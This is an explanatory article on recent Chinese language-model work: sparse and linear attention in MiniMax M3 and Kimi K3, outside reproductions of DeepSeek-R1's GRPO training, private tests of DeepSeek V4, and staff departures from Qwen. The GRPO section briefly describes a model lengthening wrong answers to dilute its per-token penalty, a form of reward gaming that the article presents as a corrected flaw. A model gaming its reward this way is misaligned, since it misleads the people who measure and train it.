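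The result may not generalise even for sliding windows. *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), about a model from Xiaomi, describes a sliding-window hybrid that matched or beat full attention once each head could learn to give little or no weight to any token. MiniMax had tried a related trick, and Sun had denied that this was the problem. MiniMax's results may therefore have more to do with the difficulty of converting a trained model than with sliding windows themselves.

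### M3 and K3

By June 2026 MiniMax had moved away from full attention again. Its M3 model has about 428 billion parameters, 23 billion of them active, and uses sparse attention in 57 of its 60 layers, according to *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (2026). In these layers a small indexer scores blocks of earlier tokens, and the model runs ordinary attention only on the highest-scoring blocks. In *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026), a test model with 109 billion parameters kept the quality of full attention on most benchmarks and needed 28.4 times less attention computation per token at one million tokens.

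This design suits the problems that Sun described. A sliding window makes distant tokens invisible to a layer, and linear attention blends them together, but sparse attention can still read a distant passage exactly if the indexer picks it. MiniMax says M3 is 9 times as fast as M2 in prefill and 15 times as fast in decode, both at one million tokens. The comparison somewhat favours M3, because M2's context window was only 192,000 tokens. Still, Sun's judgement that efficient attention had "some way to go" may have been right in October 2025, but it was out of date at MiniMax within eight months.

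Moonshot kept linear attention in Kimi K3, announced in July 2026. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, 104 billion of them active. Of its 93 layers, 69 use KDA and 24 use full attention. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) notes that this is the same pattern as in Kimi Linear, at 58 times the size. According to codepointer, the independent tester Artificial Analysis ranked K3 fourth of 580 models, well ahead of the next open model.

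K3 is strong evidence that a linear hybrid can work at the largest scales, which nobody could have known from the 48-billion-parameter model. It is weaker evidence that KDA beats full attention at that size. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) reports a roughly 2.5-fold improvement in scaling efficiency over K2, but this figure combines the effects of KDA with those of other changes to the architecture, data and training.

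Sun's warnings about software have held up best. *Kimi Linear* had said its components needed no changes to existing caching or scheduling, but when K3 came out Moonshot acknowledged that KDA "poses new challenges for conventional prefix caching". With an ordinary KV cache, the results for the first 10,000 tokens of a prompt are the first 10,000 entries, and a later prompt with the same opening can reuse them. KDA overwrites its table at every token, so the server can reuse earlier work only if it saved a copy of the table while processing the shared opening. LMSYS adapted its serving software to K3, and its *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026) warns that most of the assumptions in such software "break somewhere".

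As Sun had expected, these problems were solvable. Moonshot contributed caching code to vLLM, a widely used program for running models, and its own service reuses stored results for more than 90% of input in coding work. Sun's estimate of a few thousand tokens for the break-even point also looks right, at least for memory. Codepointer calculates that K3's KDA layers use about 222 MiB per conversation regardless of length. Full attention in those layers would use less than that for conversations shorter than about 2,900 tokens. At one million tokens, the whole model needs about 28 GB, compared with 107 GB if every layer used MLA.

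K3 also keeps several of the choices that Liu defended. Only its first layer is dense, it has about as many heads as layers (96 and 93), and it uses an even smaller share of its experts, 16 out of 896. Moonshot dropped full attention a few months later in K3.1 Pro, whose weights it released in November 2026. As Raschka explains in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, the 24 layers that still used full attention now use a sparse method that picks up to 2,048 earlier tokens. Moonshot took that method from DeepSeek.

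## Outsiders reproduce DeepSeek-R1 and test new models

DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025 with a paper on the training method, but without the training code or data. Other researchers soon tried to repeat the training, mostly on much smaller models. According to a March 2025 press report, participants in open-source projects from Microsoft Research, Tsinghua University and the start-up StepFun wrote on Zhihu about their own attempts.

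### How R1's training works

R1 learned largely by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a problem, a program scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Mathematics and code suit this method because a program can check the result. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, an experimental version, from a base model and skipped the usual first step of training on worked solutions.

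Older methods such as PPO also train a second model, the critic, to predict how well an attempt will score. The critic is often as large as the main model and so doubles the computing cost, as the hobbyist tutorial *LLM推理模型实战(中篇)* explains. DeepSeek's method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), has no critic. The model answers the same problem several times, and each answer gets an advantage, which measures how it did compared with the others:

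advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation

If four answers score 1, 0, 0 and 1, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1. Training makes the tokens in the two correct answers more likely and those in the wrong answers less likely. If only one answer in four is correct, it gets +1.73 and the others get −0.58 each, so a rare success has a bigger effect.

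If all four answers are right, or all four wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from their scores. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time will produce both right and wrong answers in only about 4% of groups of four, while one that solves it 30% of the time will do so in about 75%. The starting model therefore has to be fairly good already. RLHF Book's *Lecture 5* similarly notes that this kind of training seems to have become viable only with base models from about 2024 onwards.

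The original form of GRPO also has a flaw. It averages over the tokens in each answer, so the model can reduce the penalty on each token of a wrong answer by making the answer longer. If two wrong answers both have an advantage of −1, each token in a 100-token answer gets a penalty of 0.01, but each token in a 1,000-token answer gets only 0.001. When researchers corrected the formula in 2025, wrong answers no longer grew as long, and accuracy held up. Longer answers during training are therefore weak evidence that a model is learning to think harder.

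### How much did Qwen already know?

Many of the reproductions started from Qwen, Alibaba's family of open models, which comes in many sizes. Slides by Junxian He (2025), of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, describe SimpleRL-Zero, which trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model on 8,000 problems without worked solutions. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) also used Qwen base models in *Open-Reasoner-Zero*. Their affiliations fit the press report, but that doesn't show that they wrote any of the Zhihu posts.

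Hu and colleagues went back to PPO, with settings that make the advantage equal to the final score minus the critic's prediction. If the critic predicts 0.3 partway through an answer that turns out to be correct, the advantage is 0.7. DeepSeek had run its own experiment on the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, and StepFun's *Open-Reasoner-Zero* page reports better results than DeepSeek's on three benchmarks with a tenth of the training steps. So GRPO doesn't seem to be essential. But because both runs started from Qwen, comparing them can't show how much of the ability Qwen already had.

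The researchers who corrected GRPO also tested Qwen's 7-billion-parameter mathematics model before any reinforcement learning. Without the prompt template, the standard wording placed around each question, the model's average score on five benchmarks was 30.5 points higher than with four worked examples in the prompt. That difference is as large as many gains that people credit to training. It probably arose because Qwen's original training data included a lot of text in the form of questions and answers.

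If researchers test the starting model with a prompt that suits it badly, a reproduction can appear to show that training taught reasoning when it mainly taught the model to handle the prompt. A convincing reproduction would test the starting model with several prompts and repeat the experiment on a different model family.

Prior knowledge is a less likely explanation for the results of Xie, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Logic-RL*, who trained on artificial logic puzzles instead of published mathematics problems. In each puzzle, the model has to work out which people always lie and which always tell the truth. With two people, a random guess is right 25% of the time, and with eight, 0.4% of the time. The project's summary, *Logic-RL*, gives these accuracies:

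| Model | 2 people | 5 people | 8 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B before training | 49% | 11% | 1% |
| After training on puzzles | 99% | 92% | 67% |
| OpenAI's o1 | 83% | 38% | 20% |
| OpenAI's o3-mini, high setting | 99% | 95% | 83% |

A better prompt is unlikely to explain a rise from 1% to 67%. But the model had practised this type of puzzle, so beating o1 doesn't show that it reasons better in general. The model also started from a version of Qwen that Alibaba had already trained to follow instructions, so the experiment was not a strict replication of R1-Zero.

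Both explanations could be partly right. *RL Squeezes, SFT Expands* (Matsutani, Takashiro and colleagues, 2026) examined the paths models take through a problem as well as their final accuracy, and found that reinforcement learning narrows the range of paths while training on worked solutions widens it. On this view, R1's method mostly makes a model more reliable at things it could already do some of the time, which would explain why Qwen was such a good model to start from.

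### Private tests of DeepSeek V4

Zhihu contributors also assess finished models, but readers often cannot repeat their tests. One example is toyama nao's assessment of DeepSeek V4 in April 2026. V4 comes in a large version, Pro, and a smaller one, Flash, each with several levels of reasoning effort.

In the English excerpt from Zhihu Frontier, toyama nao says that Pro at its "max" level consistently beat GLM-5.1, the previous Chinese leader, in coding tests, and that at the "high" level it could reliably complete four full engineering tasks. The excerpt doesn't include scores, test questions or the total number of tasks, so the success rate is unknown.

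Keeping test questions private stops a laboratory from training its model on them, but readers have to trust the tester's choice of tasks and marking. Some of toyama nao's other observations are easier to check, since anyone with access to V4 Pro could look for the same patterns in their own work. For example, the model wrote about as many tokens at the max setting as at high, but called tools and read files up to 60% more, so tasks took longer without costing much more.

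In a test of Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, toyama nao allowed 15,000 tokens per answer with reasoning turned off, though complex tasks could take 20,000 to 30,000. With reasoning on, some answers went past a limit of 80,000. Running over these limits partly explains the model's lower median scores. If three of a model's five attempts run out of tokens, its median result is a failure even if the other two are perfect. Such a test measures brevity as well as ability, which is reasonable for someone paying by the token but may understate what the model can do.

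Other users' experience broadly supports the ranking of V4. The technology outlet 36Kr interviewed developers, founders and investors who had used the model for about three days, and KrASIA translated the interviews. Huang Dongxu, co-founder of the database company PingCAP, put it at about the level of Claude Sonnet 4.5 or 4.6, below Anthropic's strongest models. Li Bojie, chief scientist of Pine AI, gave a similar estimate. Chen Weipeng, founder of Loopit, said V4 still trailed the best foreign models on long, complex tasks.

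They agreed less about reliability. Toyama nao noted reduced hallucination with long inputs, while Li called hallucination and unstable tool calls serious weaknesses. Both could be right, since a model can improve on its predecessor and still make too many mistakes to work unsupervised. Hugging Face's *DeepSeek-V4* presents V4 as built to fix the ways that open models break down during long tasks. Li's criticism, though based on a trial of only three days, shows that V4 had not fixed all of them.

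Two Zhihu users who tested Alibaba's Qwen3.6 gave details that make their results easier to repeat. Jon.Xiao ran it on a PC with 16 GB of RAM and an 8 GB graphics card, and got about 16 tokens per second in a conversation of roughly 23,000 tokens. Lynn named the exact version and the card, and reported 69 correct results out of 72 (96%) in a test of tool calls, ahead of five Chinese commercial services. With only 72 questions, the true rate could plausibly be from 88% to 99%, so a rival with 66 correct answers might be just as good.

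### Analyses of V4's design

Outsiders can analyse V4's design with more confidence because DeepSeek published the model's weights and a technical report. In early May 2026, backlist, a site that rates online posts, listed two Zhihu Frontier threads on V4, one about position encoding and the other about how it divides work between chips. Independent bloggers analysed both subjects using DeepSeek's report and code.

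Position encoding gives a model information about word order. V4 uses rotary position embedding (RoPE), which treats pairs of numbers in a token's vector as arrows and turns them by an angle that grows with the token's position. If an arrow turns by 0.1 radians per position, the rotations at positions 90 and 100 differ by one radian, and so do those at 1,090 and 1,100. When attention compares two tokens, the result therefore depends on the distance between them, not on their absolute positions.

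V4 rotates only part of each vector. 1zeryu's *DeepSeek-V4* walks through code that also produces one combined vector in place of standard attention's separate key and value, which saves memory. Rotating the key is useful, but with a combined vector it also rotates the value, so the output would depend on a token's absolute position unless a later step reversed the rotation.

The design is mainly meant to save memory. haiqwa describes two kinds of attention layer that alternate through the model. One merges small groups of earlier tokens into single entries and reads only some of those entries, while the other merges far more tokens into each entry. V4 also stores the rotated numbers at two bytes each and the rest at one. A vector of 512 numbers, 64 of them rotated, would take up 576 bytes instead of 1,024.

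DeepSeek says that with a million tokens of text, V4-Pro needs 27% of V3.2's computation per token and 10% of its KV cache. A summary by jianboma also compares V4 with a common design in which each layer stores eight keys and eight values per token, each with 128 two-byte numbers, for a total of 4,096 bytes. V4 needs about 2% of this, which reduces the cache for a million tokens from 4.1 GB per layer to about 82 MB. Outsiders can check such figures from the published dimensions without running the model, but they still need tests like toyama nao's or Li's to find out how much useful information the compression loses.

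V4's parallelism builds on the system DeepSeek described in 2025, which overlapped computing with sending tokens between chips. According to BestHub's *DeepSeek‑V4 Deep Dive*, V4 processes the experts in waves and combines communication and computation in one operation. If each of four waves needs one millisecond to send and one to compute, the total falls from eight milliseconds to five, because each wave is sent while the chip computes the previous one. The real saving depends on the hardware and the traffic, and an outsider would have to measure it on a large cluster.

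### The departures from Qwen

Some commentary on Zhihu is about the laboratories, and outsiders can check much less of it. On 4 March 2026 Lin Junyang, the technical lead of Qwen, announced on X that he was stepping down. Five days later, Zhihu Frontier published an issue with "Qwen Leadership Exit" in its title. The news mattered to many people outside Alibaba, including researchers who had built on Qwen's models.

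The main first-hand statements were short and appeared on other platforms. Lin's post read "me stepping down. bye my beloved qwen." Lin told colleagues on WeChat that afternoon to carry on as planned, according to a 36Kr report quoted in translation in *Something is afoot in the land of Qwen* (Willison, 2026). *Qwen Core Team Resigns* (Zhang and Xing, 2026) quotes farewell posts by Hui Binyuan, who had led Qwen's coding models, and Kaixin Li, a core contributor. None of these statements gives a reason for leaving.

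Accounts of why Lin left came from unnamed sources. TechNode reported that Lin had resigned on 3 March while Alibaba was planning to reorganise its model teams. Willison had the impression that Lin resigned because Alibaba put a researcher hired from Google's Gemini team in charge of Qwen, but had not confirmed it. Qwen staff told 36Kr that they had far fewer resources than competitors, though that doesn't establish why Lin left.

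Even the number of people who left with Lin is uncertain. Several reports list Hui among them, and Hui posted "bye qwen, me too" after Lin's announcement. But a timeline in Caixin Global's *Alibaba's AI Model Chief Resigns* (2026) has Hui leaving in January. Although Caixin labels the timeline as AI-generated, Geopolitechs' *Inside the Stepping Down of Qwen’s Tech Lead* also places Hui's move before March, so he had probably already left when he posted. Yu Bowen, the head of post-training, does seem to have resigned at the same time as Lin.

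Lin published nothing more on X for three weeks, then published a long article about the future of AI. NetEase's *林俊旸离职后首发长文* notes that Lin's article neither explained the resignation nor answered the rumours. interconnect had meanwhile argued in *Death of Qwen and the Hundred Claws* that centralised control and revenue targets would weaken Alibaba's commitment to open models. The worry was reasonable, but it was a prediction that the departures had not confirmed. Zhihu users were running Qwen3.6 on their own graphics cards in late April, so Alibaba had not immediately stopped releasing open models.
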